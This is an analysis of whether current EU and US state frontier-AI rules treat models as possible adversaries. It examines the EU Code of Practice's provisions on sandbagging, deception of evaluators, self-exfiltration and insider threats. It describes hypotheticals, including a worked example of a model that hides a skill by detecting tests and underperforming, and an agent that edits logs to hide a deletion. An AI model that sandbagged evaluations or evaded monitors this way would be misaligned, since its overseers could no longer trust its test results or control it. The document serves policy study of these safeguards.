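# Whether Current Frontier AI Rules Assume an Adversarial Model

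## What it means for a rule to distrust the model

Frontier AI models are the most capable general-purpose AI models, such as those behind ChatGPT and Claude. Since 2025, the European Union and three American states (California, New York and Illinois) have adopted rules specifically for the companies that train them. The rules cover harms that people might cause with a model's help, such as by building a biological weapon or carrying out a cyberattack. They also cover "loss of control", which the EU uses to mean people losing the ability to reliably direct, modify or shut down a model.

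Provisions on loss of control can assume that the model is a powerful tool that sometimes breaks, so people need to watch it and be able to switch it off. They can also assume that the model may deceive its testers and work around their controls. Safeguards that suit a faulty tool can fail badly against a deceptive model. For example, a stop button works well for malfunctions but offers little protection against a model that waits to misbehave until nobody is there to press it.

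### Two premises

Suppose a developer wants to know whether its new model could help an amateur break into a hospital's network. Staff give the model a set of hacking tasks, and it fails nearly all of them. They trust the result and conclude that the model cannot hack. They are relying on the supervised-tool premise that people can observe, understand, correct and stop a model, and that harm comes from misuse or malfunction.

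Another developer runs the same tasks and gets the same score, but then asks how far the score can be trusted if the model behaved in the test in a way that would help it get released, whatever is or isn't going on inside it. This developer works from the untrusted-model premise, which holds that a model might deliberately work against its developer, so safety must not depend on the model's good behaviour. The term "untrusted" comes from AI control, a branch of safety research that studies how to use models safely even if they are trying to cause harm.

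Suppose, for illustration, that a model without a skill fails a test of it 95% of the time, while a model that has the skill and does its best fails 10% of the time. A failed test then favours "lacks the skill" over "has it" by 9.5 to 1. But if the model has the skill and hides it, which researchers call sandbagging, it fails as often as a model without the skill. The ratio is then 1 to 1, and a failed test favours neither explanation. The tasks and the score are the same in both cases, so the value of the evidence depends on whether the model is assumed to be doing its best.

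Lawmakers can adopt the untrusted-model premise without predicting that models are hostile, just as a bank can require two signatures on large transfers without accusing its cashiers of theft. In a 2024 text, AISI, the British government's AI Security Institute, said that researchers disagree widely about whether sufficiently capable models will try to subvert control measures. A lawmaker who is unsure can still ask for safeguards that hold either way.

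A rule does not distrust the model merely because it recognises that models go wrong. A misaligned model, meaning one that pursues aims or shows behaviour its developer or users did not intend, may or may not undermine its own supervision. For example, an AI agent told to free up disk space might delete the customer database. If the deletion shows up in the log and an operator halts the agent, supervision has worked, though too late to save the database. But if the agent also edits the log to hide the deletion, the operator won't know to step in.

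There is a respectable argument for not worrying about any of this yet. AISI held in the same text that the models of the day lacked the capabilities for irreversible loss of human control, so that capability tests were enough to show they did not pose that risk. What a model cannot do, it cannot do out of malice either. But this works only for as long as people can believe the capability tests, and those are exactly what a sandbagging model would spoil. (A weak model is presumably also bad at sandbagging, which helps.)

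### The supervised tool in law

Article 14 of the EU AI Act, on human oversight, is a clean specimen of the supervised-tool premise. It does not concern frontier models as such. It concerns AI systems in uses that the Act classes as high-risk, for example remote biometric identification. The text on the European Commission's *Article 14* page requires providers to build and supply these systems so that the people overseeing them can do several things:

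- understand the system's capacities and limitations, and monitor it for anomalies, dysfunctions and unexpected performance;
- interpret its output correctly;
- decide not to use it, or disregard, override or reverse what it produces;
- interrupt it through a "stop" button or similar procedure that brings it to a halt in a safe state.

All of these abilities assume that the system's visible behaviour is a fair guide to what it is doing. The article places the risks in intended use and reasonably foreseeable misuse. The one psychological weakness it warns of is automation bias, people's habit of relying too much on a machine's output. For biometric identification, it adds a sound safeguard against error by requiring two competent people to verify a match separately before anyone acts on it, with some exceptions for law enforcement and border control.

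A generous reading of "anomalies" could include deception, but the duty would still cover only what people are able to detect. Article 14 also does not require the stop button to work on a system that resists it. That seems fine for most high-risk systems, such as software that ranks job applicants, which would not try to resist. A rule built on the untrusted-model premise would also require a stop button, and would add a duty to show that it works when the system resists.

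### Four objects of distrust

A regulator can distrust at least four parties: outside attackers, users, the developer and the model. The wording of the rules is often unclear about which of these the drafters had in mind.

Outside attackers have no authorised access and want to steal or sabotage. They usually target the model's weights, the numbers that training produces and that make up the model. New York's Responsible AI Safety and Education Act (RAISE Act) requires large developers to publish a document on their safety practices, including how they secure unreleased weights, according to *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026), an alert from the law firm Wiley. The law also requires them to report any unauthorised exfiltration of weights that results in death or injury. This most naturally refers to theft by a person, but the wording as Wiley gives it doesn't specify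 who takes the weights, so it might also cover self-exfiltration, in which a model copies its own weights out of secure storage.

Users have legitimate access and may abuse it. The New York law counts expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon as a catastrophic risk, mainly out of concern about the person asking. The word "adversarial" usually refers to such users as well. Article 55 of the AI Act, as reproduced in artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Article 55*, requires developers of the most powerful models to conduct and document "adversarial testing". Testers commonly do this by playing hostile users and writing prompts to coax the model into something it ought to refuse. The adversary in these tests is the user, with the model closer to a target, so the word "adversarial" in a statute is weak evidence that its drafters saw the model as an adversary.

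Audit requirements reflect distrust of the developer. From 2028, large developers in Illinois must undergo yearly audits by independent third parties, and neither side may have a financial interest in the other, as Crowell & Moring's *Illinois Imposes Transparency and Safety Obligations on Frontier AI Systems* explains. The EU's Code of Practice, which spells out how developers can meet their duties, similarly requires them to fix their levels of acceptable risk in advance. CSET (2025), a policy research centre at Georgetown University, points out that this keeps them from loosening their standards just before a release. These rules are sensible protection against a company that flatters its own results under commercial pressure, but they do little about a model that games the tests. If the model underperforms on purpose, even a fully independent auditor with accurate test logs can reach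 the wrong conclusion.

A rule distrusts the model itself when it treats the model as the one doing the deceiving. New York's law does this in its definition of a critical safety incident, which developers must report. IRMI's *The New York Responsible Artificial Intelligence Safety and Education (RAISE)* reproduces the definition, which includes a model using deceptive techniques against its developer to subvert the developer's controls or monitoring. The deception counts only if it occurs outside a test designed to provoke it and demonstrates a materially increased catastrophic risk.

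A single provision can express distrust of both the model and its users. For example, the Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Elicitation for Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (2025) paraphrases an appendix of the EU Code as requiring test methods that minimise deception by the model and match the capabilities of people who might misuse it.

### Five questions for reading a rule

Classifying the parties that rules may distrust shows a reader which ones to look for in a text. The reader can then use five questions to assess how far the text treats the model as a possible opponent.

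1. Does the text name the model itself as a possible source of hostile or deceptive action? General words such as "risk", "misuse" and "adversarial" don't count, for the reasons above.
2. Does it allow that the model may falsify test evidence? A rule can require extensive testing and still take every score at face value.
3. Must safeguards be shown to hold if the model works against them? It is one thing to have monitoring and another to show that it catches a model that is trying to avoid it.
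4. Does the duty begin with internal use, before release? Internal use is a developer's use of its own model inside the company. A model bent on subverting its developer would get its first chance there, possibly with access to the company's code and servers, and a rule that starts at release would start too late.
5. Does it rely on a person noticing and stopping the problem?

A "yes" to any of the first four questions suggests that a rule assumes an untrusted model, and a "yes" to the last suggests that it assumes a supervised tool. The last is the easiest to read too much into, because nearly every safety regime involves people somewhere. The distinction depends on whether the regime has another safeguard if those people miss the problem.

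Article 14 treats the system as a supervised tool. It relies on a person to notice a problem and step in. Providers must design for this oversight before they sell the system, but the oversight itself happens while the system is in use. The article does not describe hostile acts by the system or falsified tests, and it does not require proof that oversight would still work if the system resisted.

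### Listing a hazard and proving a safeguard

A rule may mention a deceptive model yet require almost nothing of anyone, so noting only whether it mentions one can mislead. Legal requirements come in four strengths, which are easy to compare using self-exfiltration as the example hazard.

The weakest way for a rule to distrust the model is to list the hazard. A definition mentions models that copy themselves to outside systems, but the developer's only duty, if any, is to report the event afterwards. Taken alone, New York's item on deceptive models is of this kind. *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* describes a 72-hour reporting period that starts when the developer determines that an incident has occurred, or learns enough to reasonably believe that one has. By then the model has already deceived someone, and if nobody discovers the deception, the period never starts.

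A rule can go further and require the developer to assess how likely self-exfiltration is and how bad it would be, though the developer may rate the risk as low and proceed. CSET notes that the EU Code requires developers to always assess four risks: loss of control, cyber offence, harmful manipulation, and chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear threats. New York will require large developers to send the state quarterly summaries of any assessments of catastrophic risk from internal use.

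A duty to have a safeguard, such as a cap on how much data can leave the servers that hold the weights, is even stronger. The safeguard offers real protection and may well stop a model that tries to copy itself out, but this duty does not require the developer to show that it would.

The strongest requirement is proof that the safeguard works, in this case that the cap still holds when the model is trying to get around it. That proof could, for example, be a safety case, which is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe in a stated setting.

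Only the demand for proof amounts to the full untrusted-model premise, because a developer can satisfy the weaker requirements with evidence that depends on an unstated assumption that the model is cooperative. For example, a company might report that no model has tripped the cap on outgoing data in a year of operation. One would expect that record if the cap works and models have tested it, but also if no model has tried to exceed it or if one has found another way out.

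### Legal status in December 2026

The texts differ a good deal in legal force. In the EU, the binding provision is Article 55 of the AI Act, which has applied since 2 August 2025 to general-purpose models "with systemic risk". CSET gives the current threshold for this category as training with more than 10²⁵ floating-point operations (basic arithmetic steps). Article 55 is brief, and the safety and security chapter of the European Commission's *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (2025) supplies the detail.

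The Code is voluntary, but developers have limited freedom to ignore it. The European Commission tells them they can rely on the safety chapter to comply with the Act, and those that do not sign must demonstrate compliance by other means, according to the Commission's *General FAQ*. Signatories include Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI, with xAI signing only the safety chapter and Meta declining as of January 2026, according to the Wikipedia article *General-Purpose AI Code of Practice*. Since 2 August 2026 the Commission has also been able to enforce the Act against these companies. Its *The Commissions’ enforcement powers related to AI Act obligations* (2026) lists access to models for evaluation, orders to reduce risks, fines of up to 3% of global annual turnover, and withdrawal from the market. Article 14 does not apply yet, because the high-risk rules start on 2 December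 2027, or 2 August 2028 for AI inside regulated products, according to the Commission's *Timeline for the Implementation of the EU AI Act*.

The Paypers' *New York RAISE Act* (2026) reports that California's SB 53, which took effect in January 2026, is the only one of the three state laws in force. New York's governor signed the final version of the RAISE Act on 27 March 2026, and it takes effect on 1 January 2027. Both laws cover models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations, ten times the EU's threshold, and both impose their heavier duties only on developers with annual revenue above $500 million. One of those duties is to publish a frontier AI framework that explains how the developer assesses and reduces catastrophic risk. Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act to Align More Closely with California* finds the framework duties identical in the two states. In New York, a large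 developer that breaks its own framework also breaks the law and faces penalties of up to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones.

Illinois's SB 315 takes effect on 1 January 2027, but Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026) notes that the framework and audit duties do not begin until 1 January 2028.

Federal law could still override all three but so far has not. In July 2025 the Senate voted 99 to 1 to strip a ten-year moratorium on state AI laws from a budget bill. The executive branch then acted through a December 2025 order that set up a Justice Department task force to challenge state AI laws, a White House legislative framework in March 2026, and a proposed policy statement from the Federal Trade Commission in July. None of these is a statute, as Broadband Breakfast's *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase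 State AI* (2026) stresses. On 2 December, Keith's *Panelists Debate Federal Preemption as States Take Lead on AI Regulation* (2026) still described the states as acting without comprehensive federal legislation.

Representatives Jay Obernolte and Lori Trahan introduced the FRONTIER Act on 23 July 2026. In its original form, it would stop states from imposing further substantive duties on developers for risk disclosure, outside audits or incident reporting, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Tech Trade Group CCIA Makes the Case for One AI Rulebook* (2026). These are roughly the duties the state laws impose. In November, after the Democrats won both chambers, Trahan released an outline of a rewrite that would preserve state laws more protective than the federal one. *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) relays a Politico report that Obernolte has not agreed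 to the changes. The full text of the rewrite was still unpublished at the end of November, so nobody can yet check which state provisions would count as more protective.

| Text | Legal force | In force from | Whom it binds |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, Article 55 | Binding | 2 August 2025; Commission enforcement from 2 August 2026 | Providers of general-purpose models with systemic risk (above 10²⁵ operations) |
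| EU Code of Practice, safety chapter | Voluntary; a recognised way to comply with Article 55 | Published 10 July 2025 | Signatories |
| EU AI Act, Article 14 | Binding once it applies | 2 December 2027 or 2 August 2028 | Providers of high-risk AI systems |
| California SB 53 | State law | January 2026 | Frontier developers (above 10²⁶ operations); more duties above $500 million in revenue |
| New York RAISE Act | State law | 1 January 2027 | Same thresholds as California |
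| Illinois SB 315 | State law | 1 January 2027; frameworks and audits from 1 January 2028 | Frontier developers; frameworks and audits for large ones only |
| Company frameworks | Company documents that state law requires | With the framework duty in each state | The large developer that publishes the framework |
| Guidance from the British and American AI institutes | Advisory | Not applicable | Nobody |

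## How the EU Code of Practice tests models that may deceive their evaluators

Article 55 of the EU AI Act, as published on artificialintelligenceact.eu, gives developers of the most powerful models four duties. They must evaluate the model with standardised methods that reflect the state of the art, assess and reduce "systemic" risks (large-scale risks specific to the most capable models), report serious incidents, and keep the model and its hardware secure. The article doesn't mention deception, and a developer could meet all four duties as written while assuming the model is a supervised tool.

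The European Commission's *Recital 110* comes a little closer to describing an adversarial model. Recitals explain the purpose of an EU law and guide its interpretation, but they impose no duties. This one lists risks from "potential intentional misuse or unintended issues of control relating to alignment with human ...", which treats misuse by people as deliberate and control problems as accidental. It also mentions models making copies of themselves, but not that a model might conceal the copying.

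In EU rules, the Code of Practice addresses the possibility that a model deceives its testers. Independent experts prepared the Code, according to the European Commission's *The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (2025). Its safety chapter, *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models Safety and Security Chapter* by Samwald, Bengio and colleagues (2025), sets out ten commitments. Numbered "measures" detail each commitment, and appendices specify the tests.

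### Loss of control as a compulsory risk

Three of the Code's four compulsory risks (weapons, cyberattacks and manipulation) concern what a model enables people to do, and the entries for weapons and cyberattacks both mention lower barriers for "malicious actors". The entry for the fourth, loss of control, involves no malicious person. In Appendix 1.4, Samwald and colleagues trace this risk to sources such as misalignment, deception, self-replication, power-seeking and a model's resistance to changes in its goals. The text therefore fairly clearly names the model as a possible source of hostile or deceptive action.

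Appendix 1.3 lists the sources of systemic risk in more detail. It separates capabilities (what a model can do) from propensities (what it tends to do). The capabilities include evading human oversight and detecting when it is being evaluated. The propensities include harmful resistance to goal modification and "colluding" with other AI models.

The distinction between capability and propensity matters a lot for testing. A model's ability to recognise a test does no harm if the model behaves as it would anywhere else, but it becomes a problem if the model also tends to deceive.

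The propensity list also includes hallucination, discriminatory bias and unreliable performance, which are ordinary product faults. The drafters put quotation marks around "colluding", "goal-pursuing" and "power-seeking", perhaps because they didn't want to claim that models have intentions. The list is used only to identify risks. A developer has to consider collusion as a potential source of risk, but this appendix does not require the developer to show that its model won't collude.

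Apollo Research, an organisation that studies deceptive behaviour in AI models, argues in *All Governances Papers* that policymakers still lack an "actionable, shared understanding" of "loss of control". The paper cites the EU Code and California's SB 53 as texts that use the term. Under the Code's definition, it is unclear whether people have lost the ability to "reliably" shut down a model that ignores one shutdown command in a thousand.

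### A definition of deception that does not require intent

The Code's glossary defines deception as model behaviour that systematically produces false beliefs in others. This includes behaviour that evades oversight in pursuit of some goal. The glossary's example is a model that detects an evaluation and underperforms, which is commonly called sandbagging.

The general part of this definition does not depend on the model's intent. If a model solves 60% of a set of tasks when they look like ordinary work but only 10% when they look like a test, its test score gives evaluators a false belief about its abilities. A repeatable gap of that size is good evidence that the effect is systematic, and the developer can act on it without deciding whether the model meant to mislead anyone. This seems sensible, since nobody can reliably prove what a model intends.

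The drawback is that this definition is broad enough to cover a model that always gives the same wrong date for a treaty. Such a model systematically produces false beliefs, but few people would call that deception. The Code also limits how narrowly a developer can read the definition. Its separate entry for the word "including" makes whatever follows that word part of a term's minimum content, so a developer cannot define deception in a way that leaves out evading oversight.

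### Getting an honest score

The central duty is in Appendix 3.2 and concerns elicitation, which means getting a model to show everything it can do. The Code requires developers to use at least state-of-the-art techniques that minimise two separate risks: "under-elicitation" and "model deception during model evaluations (e.g. sandbagging)".

Under-elicitation occurs when testers fail to bring out a model's full abilities, for example because they forget to give it a web browser that it will have in real use. In sandbagging, the model deliberately underperforms. By separating the two, the drafters accepted that a model can falsify test evidence by scoring low even when the testers did their job well.

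The suggested techniques include giving the model more computing time, better tools and better prompts. These mostly help with under-elicitation. A clearer prompt helps a model that misunderstood the task, but a sandbagging model understood it perfectly well. Fine-tuning, a round of further training, is more promising. Testers can train the model briefly on correct solutions to similar tasks, and a model that already has the skill should improve faster than one that must learn it from nothing. (This assumes that the model doesn't also underperform in training.)

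Measure 3.2 suggests another useful method, "model organisms", which are models that researchers deliberately give a flaw to study it. A developer could train a model to sandbag and then check whether its tests detect the sandbagging. This would come close to proving that the tests work, but the measure lists model organisms only as one example, alongside question-and-answer sets and standard benchmarks.

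Under the Code's requirements for scientific rigour, developers must also ensure "external validity", meaning that test results are a fair proxy for the model's behaviour outside the test. Results fail this requirement if the model behaves differently because it has recognised the test. The glossary suggests that developers document how the test environment differs from the real world. To show that results are accurate within the test, it suggests reading reasoning traces and using techniques that measure or reduce the model's ability to evade oversight.

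The Code's glossary defines "state of the art" as going beyond accepted best practice, so a developer can't simply copy what its competitors do. But Appendix 3.2 regulates the developer's methods, requiring it to minimise the risk of deception with the best techniques available. If those techniques still miss a sandbagging model, the developer has arguably done what the Code requires.

The duty also applies only to the full risk assessment, which Appendix 3 governs and which developers must complete at least before they place a model on the market. During development, Measure 1.2 requires "lighter-touch" evaluations at trigger points that the developer chooses, and these need not follow Appendix 3. Worrying results from the lighter tests should lead to deeper ones, but a sandbagging model would produce reassuring results, so it could spend weeks working inside the company before anyone tested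 it with deception in mind.

The Act itself is unclear about this period. Article 55 covers risks that stem from development, yet the definition of a general-purpose AI model on artificialintelligenceact.eu excludes models used only for research, development or prototyping before release. The European Commission applies its guidance for providers to models used internally if that use is essential to a product or service for others or affects people's rights in the EU. An unreleased model that writes code for its developer's next model might well fall outside that description. So the Code starts to apply before release, but its protection against deceptive test results may not start that early.

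### What evaluators get to see

Internal and external evaluators need more than the model's final answers to detect deception. Appendix 3.4 requires developers to give evaluation teams adequate access, which may include the model's internal numerical states, its chains of thought (the reasoning it writes out before answering) and the version with the fewest safety restrictions. The appendix describes at least 20 business days as an appropriate amount of time for most evaluations.

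Independent external evaluators must take part before release unless the developer has shown that the model is "similarly safe or safer" than an earlier one, or has searched early and found nobody qualified. If it found nobody qualified, the developer must allow for the extra uncertainty.

Measure 3.5 extends outside access to the period after release. Developers must give an adequate number of independent evaluators free access to the most capable version on the market and to the corresponding version with the fewest safety restrictions, including both versions' chains of thought where available. Developers must not retaliate against evaluators who follow the rules, and they normally cannot delay publication of the findings by more than 30 business days.

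Access to an unrestricted version of a model helps testers find out whether the model refused a task or couldn't do it, which is very useful for judging what a malicious user might get out of it. It is less useful against sandbagging, because removing the refusals doesn't necessarily remove a habit of underperforming in tests. Access to chains of thought is more promising for detecting sandbagging, since a model that plans to fail may write the plan down.

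The model may also not write its reasoning down. Elsewhere in the chapter, Samwald and colleagues mention "unfaithful chain-of-thought traces" as something developers might try to prevent by filtering the training data. Developers must also describe the limitations of their safety measures in their report to the AI Office, the Commission body that supervises them. The drafters' example of a limitation is that training on examples of bad behaviour can make future bad behaviour harder to identify. A developer could therefore train away the visible signs of deception and leave the deception in place.

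Developers may not train their models on the inputs and outputs of outside evaluators' test runs without permission. The obvious purpose is to stop companies from training models to pass the tests, but the rule also keeps models from learning what those tests look like.

The AI Office sees less. The report it receives must include at least five random samples of inputs and outputs from each relevant evaluation, plus any transcript that materially informs the understanding of a risk. Suppose a model reveals its sandbagging in 5% of transcripts and the developer hasn't noticed. Five random samples would have about a 23% chance of including at least one of these transcripts, while a hundred would have a 99% chance. The Office can request more samples, but it needs a reason to do so.

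### Testing whether the safeguards hold

A developer that has measured a model's true abilities must then find out whether its safeguards contain the model. Appendix 3.3 requires developers to evaluate how well the safeguards work, including under "adversarial pressure". Developers must take into account how far anyone or anything has "circumvented, deactivated, or subverted" them.

The wording leaves open who does the subverting. It covers a user who tricks a content filter and, on a natural reading, a model that disables its own monitoring. But the only examples of adversarial pressure are attacks by people, who either retrain a model to remove its restrictions (fine-tuning attacks) or write prompts to get around them (jailbreaking). A developer that tests its safeguards only against clever users can cite those examples in its defence.

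The safety margin in Measure 4.1 has the same open wording. When developers decide whether a risk is acceptable, they must leave room for error in the sources of risk, such as later gains in capability; in the assessment, such as under-elicitation; and in the safeguards, which someone or something might circumvent, deactivate or subvert. The margin must be "appropriate for the systemic risk", but the Code gives no figure or method for calculating one.

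### Why capability tiers fit both premises

To decide what is acceptable, developers divide each risk into tiers and specify in advance which safeguards each tier requires. Under Measure 4.1, the tiers must be measurable, and at least one must lie above the level the model has reached. Developers must define the tiers by capability for the four compulsory risks, which include loss of control, but can use another kind of criterion for some other systemic risks. They may add propensity, risk estimates or other measures to the capability tiers.

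Someone who distrusts models has good reason to like tiers defined by capability. A tier such as "can copy its weights out of a test network" doesn't depend on whether the model would ever try to. A deceptive model can fake a propensity test by behaving well while people are watching. To fake a capability test, it has to hide a skill that testers are actively trying to draw out, which is presumably harder.

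Someone who regards models as tools can like the capability rule just as much, because engineers also rate a crane by the load it can lift. The tier, the test and the score would be the same whether or not the drafters assumed an adversarial model, so the rule alone is little evidence of what they assumed.

The option to add propensity could make a developer's risk tiers looser or stricter. One developer might decide that a model reaches the dangerous tier only if it can evade monitoring and also does so unprompted in more than 1% of tests. A capable model that behaved well in the tests would stay below that tier, and the developer would be relying on its good behaviour. Another developer might lower the capability threshold for any model it has caught deceiving testers. The Code permits both, although the first developer would still have to justify why its tiers keep the risk acceptable.

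### Where the Code falls back on supervision

Measure 5.1 requires safeguards to be "sufficiently robust under adversarial pressure" and gives the same two examples of human pressure as Appendix 3.3. It then lists eight kinds of safeguard a developer could use. The last kind covers "other emerging" techniques, including defence against "a model's ability to subvert its other safety mitigations". The list is optional, so a developer can satisfy the measure without any such defence if its other safeguards are appropriate.

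There is a decent argument that the AI Office could demand more. The Code's examples of adversarial pressure are only examples, and the chapter's recitals call for a purposive interpretation focused on assessing and mitigating systemic risk. The glossary defines "appropriate" as suitable and necessary for that purpose. The Code says that loss of control may emerge from deception, and a monitor that fails against a deceptive model is hardly a suitable safeguard against loss of control.

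A developer could reply that the drafters explicitly treated the model as a possible adversary in the security provisions, which list AI models among potential insider threats. Their use of only human examples in Measure 5.1 therefore looks deliberate. The Office's reading fits the chapter's purpose better, but a developer could hardly have been certain of it in advance.

The minimum standard for elicitation is also designed around human misuse. Developers must at least match the elicitation abilities of the "misuse actors" relevant to the scenario, and must test the model with the tools and software it is likely to have when it is used. The comparison with misuse actors works well for biological weapons, because testers should try as hard as a terrorist would. In a pure loss-of-control scenario, there may be no misuse actor to match. Testing with realistic tools still helps, and the general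 duty to minimise deception still applies, but the minimum standard does not require testers to match the model's own ability to conceal what it can do.

The Code relies most clearly on supervision in Appendix 2, which lets developers skip some steps, such as using independent external evaluators, for a model that is "similarly safe or safer" than a "safe reference model". One condition is that the developer has "sufficient visibility" into the reference model's characteristics, including its capabilities and propensities. The appendix assumes that developers have this visibility into every model they built themselves.

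Under the untrusted-model premise, developers can't infer what a model tends to do from having built it. The Code assumes otherwise only for the exemption, so it would be unfair to attribute that assumption to the whole chapter. However, the exemption requires the new model to score no higher than the reference model on relevant benchmarks, apart from negligible or immaterial differences, and a sandbagging model meets that condition more easily than an honest one. The Code reduces this danger by requiring developers to run the benchmarks to the standards of Measure 3.2 and to leave a sufficiently wide safety margin for measurement error.

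### A sandbagging model on its way to release

The provisions depend on one another, so they are easier to explain with a single invented model. Its developer worries that the model might secretly do things nobody asked for, and tests whether it can complete a hidden side task without the monitoring software noticing. The developer's second tier for loss of control begins at a 20% success rate on this test and requires much stricter monitoring than the first.

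The model can succeed 60% of the time, but it recognises the test in four out of five runs and fails those on purpose. It succeeds in 60% of the remaining fifth, so its measured score is 12%.

1. **Elicitation.** The developer gives the model realistic tools, tries better prompts and fine-tunes it on similar tasks. If fine-tuning draws out the hidden skill, the score jumps towards 60% and the sandbagging has failed. In this case the score stays at 12%.
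2. **Reading the reasoning.** Testers go through the chains of thought. A line such as "this looks like an evaluation" would give them reason to doubt the score, but they find nothing of the kind.
3. **Outside evaluation.** Independent evaluators bring their own version of the test. If it were realistic enough to cut recognition from four runs in five to one in two, the score would rise to 30% and the model would land in the second tier. Here their test looks much like the developer's, and they also get 12%.
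4. **Safety margin.** The developer assumes that better elicitation could raise the score by half, to 18%, which is still below the line. A margin that covered the sandbagging would have to multiply the score by five.
5. **Acceptance.** The model goes into the first tier, and the developer judges the risk acceptable with its ordinary monitoring.

A falsely low capability score also weakens the testing of safeguards. Appendix 3.3 scales this testing to how much the acceptance decision depends on the safeguards. If the score leads the developer to think the model lacks the skill to get past the monitor, the decision hardly depends on the monitor, and light testing seems enough. The developer then loses the main reason to test the monitor thoroughly, even though the monitor matters because the model is more capable than its score suggests.

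The developer sends its report to the AI Office by the time the model goes on the market. The report must justify releasing the model and state the foreseeable conditions under which that justification would fail. The Code does not require the Office to approve the model before release. If someone later notices that the model has evaded the monitor, the developer must reassess the risk and may have to restrict or withdraw the model. Until then, the model could serve as the safe reference for its successors.

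The developer did not clearly breach the Code in this case. It took deception seriously, used good methods and added a margin. Realistic tests were the best chance of catching the model. A rule requiring the monitor to work against a model with the full 60% success rate would have protected people even after every test had failed.

### How the wording changed between drafts

The Code's drafters did not start with the idea of a model that deceives its evaluators. The first draft appeared on 14 November 2024 and the second on 19 December, according to the European Commission's *Second Draft of the General-Purpose AI Code of Practice published* (2024). The law firm Gilbert + Tobin reports that the first draft described loss of control as the inability to control powerful autonomous models. Deception was listed as a dangerous capability alongside persuasion and manipulation, while the examples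 of dangerous propensities in DLA Piper's *EU AI Office publishes a first draft* are bias and confabulation (making things up). Listed this way, deception looks like a skill that a model might use on the public as much as on its developer.

The European Commission's *Second Draft General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (2024) renamed the risk "loss of human oversight". Its examples included evading oversight and a tendency to "deceive" (the draft's quotation marks), and its list of propensities included that tendency too. The draft mentioned a model's ability to reason about itself and its environment, but its list of capabilities did not include knowing when the model is being evaluated. It also moved automated AI research, a separate risk in the first draft, into the renamed category.

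The third draft, released on 11 March 2025 (CADE, *EU Releases Third Draft of General-Purpose AI Code of Practice*, 2025), seems to have included "loss of control" again. METR, a non-profit that evaluates frontier models, based its example of a company framework mainly on this draft, and that example, *Safety and Security Framework*, has the same four risks as the final Code. In a joint letter, CDT (2025), a digital rights organisation, and other civil society groups argued that omitting other risks from a list that included loss of control could mislead developers about their duties.

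The drafters also dropped the key performance indicators that accompanied the measures in the second draft. The European Commission's *Third Draft General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (2025) said not to expect them in the final version either. The published Code therefore has no indicator for how well a developer has minimised deception, so the AI Office has to judge the methods case by case.

The Code's vocabulary moved a long way towards the untrusted-model premise in the eight months to July 2025. The July text drops the quotation marks around "deceive" and defines deception in terms of evading oversight. It also lists evading oversight as a separate capability, and adds a model's ability to know that it is being evaluated. Loss of control is now defined as people losing the ability to direct, modify or shut down the model.

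### Enforcement since August 2026

According to SCL's *EU General-Purpose AI Code of Practice now available* (2025), the Commission's enforcement powers cover new models from 2026 and existing ones only from 2027. Older models can already be used in the exemption described above, since a model on the market before the Code's publication can be a safe reference model without the full assessment. This probably matters little at the frontier, where new models tend to score well above those of mid-2025.

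In September 2026, the European Commission still offered the July 2025 edition on its page for the Code. The chairs and vice-chairs who drafted the chapter had suggested regular reviews, for example every two years, which would put the first in mid-2027. Between reviews, they suggested continuous guidance from the AI Office, with emergency updates only in rare cases. Their statement appears in the Future of Life Institute's *Safety & Security Chapter*. Signatories have set up a taskforce, chaired by the AI Office, to apply the Code consistently.

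Guidance matters more for sandbagging than for most of the chapter because the duty in Appendix 3.2 depends on what counts as state of the art, which someone at the regulator has to know. The chairs doubted that the Commission was equipped for this. They praised the AI Office's staff but warned that following developments at the frontier was "nobody's job". They called for a technical foresight unit and for 100 people in the AI safety unit.

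The Commission can demand access to models and run its own evaluations. A model that recognises its developer's tests might recognise the Commission's too. The Commission's best advantage would be tests that are new to the model and look like ordinary work.

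## How the EU Code of Practice treats the model as an insider threat

After a model passes its tests, whether or not it passed them by deception, its developer may use it internally to write code and run experiments with real file access. The Code's security provisions cover this use and contain the Code's clearest statement that a model may be an adversary. The glossary of the safety chapter, which the European Commission published in July 2025, defines insider threats as "hostile operations by humans, AI models, and/or AI systems" with access to sensitive resources. Its examples include senior managers, disgruntled employees, industrial spies who have infiltrated the company, and model self-exfiltration.

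Appendix 4.4 adds a duty to the definition by requiring developers to protect against insider threats, including "(self-)exfiltration or sabotage carried out by models". This wording identifies models as the source of the sabotage, whereas the Code's wording on "subverted" safeguards doesn't specify who subverts them.

The definition also covers AI models without systemic risk. In this chapter, "model" on its own means a general-purpose model with systemic risk, but "AI model" means any AI model. A small coding assistant that the developer bought from another company can therefore count as an insider threat.

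### What security practice means by an insider

*Defining Insider Threats*, a page from the US cybersecurity agency CISA, defines an insider as any person who has or had authorised access to an organisation's resources, or knowledge of them. This includes employees who want revenge for a missed promotion, as well as those who ignore security updates or send a confidential file to a competitor by mistyping an email address. Insiders may also work with an outside criminal group, which CISA calls a collusive threat.

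Insiders are dangerous because most security measures are designed to keep strangers out. Martin and Mercer (2025), in *I'm Sorry Dave*, point out that an insider already has legitimate access and understands the organisation's security arrangements. They define a human insider as a person whom an organisation trusts with access and who abuses that trust in ways that could do harm. They observe that the definition works for AI if "entity" replaces "person".

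Few official texts treat AI models as potential insider threats. *Misaligned AI as a New Insider Risk* (Pistillo, Stix and colleagues, 2026) reviewed American government definitions and found that most refer to "a person" or to "personnel", so existing insider threat programmes may not cover models. CISA revised its insider threat guide on 9 September 2026. *CISA Updates Insider Threat Guide*, in Infosecurity Magazine, reports that the new material on AI covers its use to manipulate or deceive. SecureWorld's *Insider Threat Guide Puts AI Manipulation, Machine Identities on Radar* (2026) notes that the guide leaves out the insider risk that AI systems themselves create. The EU Code had included models among insider threats fourteen months before the revision.

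The Code is narrower on intent, however, than ordinary practice. CISA counts harm that an insider does "wittingly or unwittingly", whereas the Code's definition requires a hostile operation, and the only accident it includes is the leakage of a model. The Code does not define "hostile", which is awkward because a model's intent is so hard to prove. Martin and Mercer warn that apparent deceit may just be a by-product of probabilistic reasoning applied to an ambiguous prompt.

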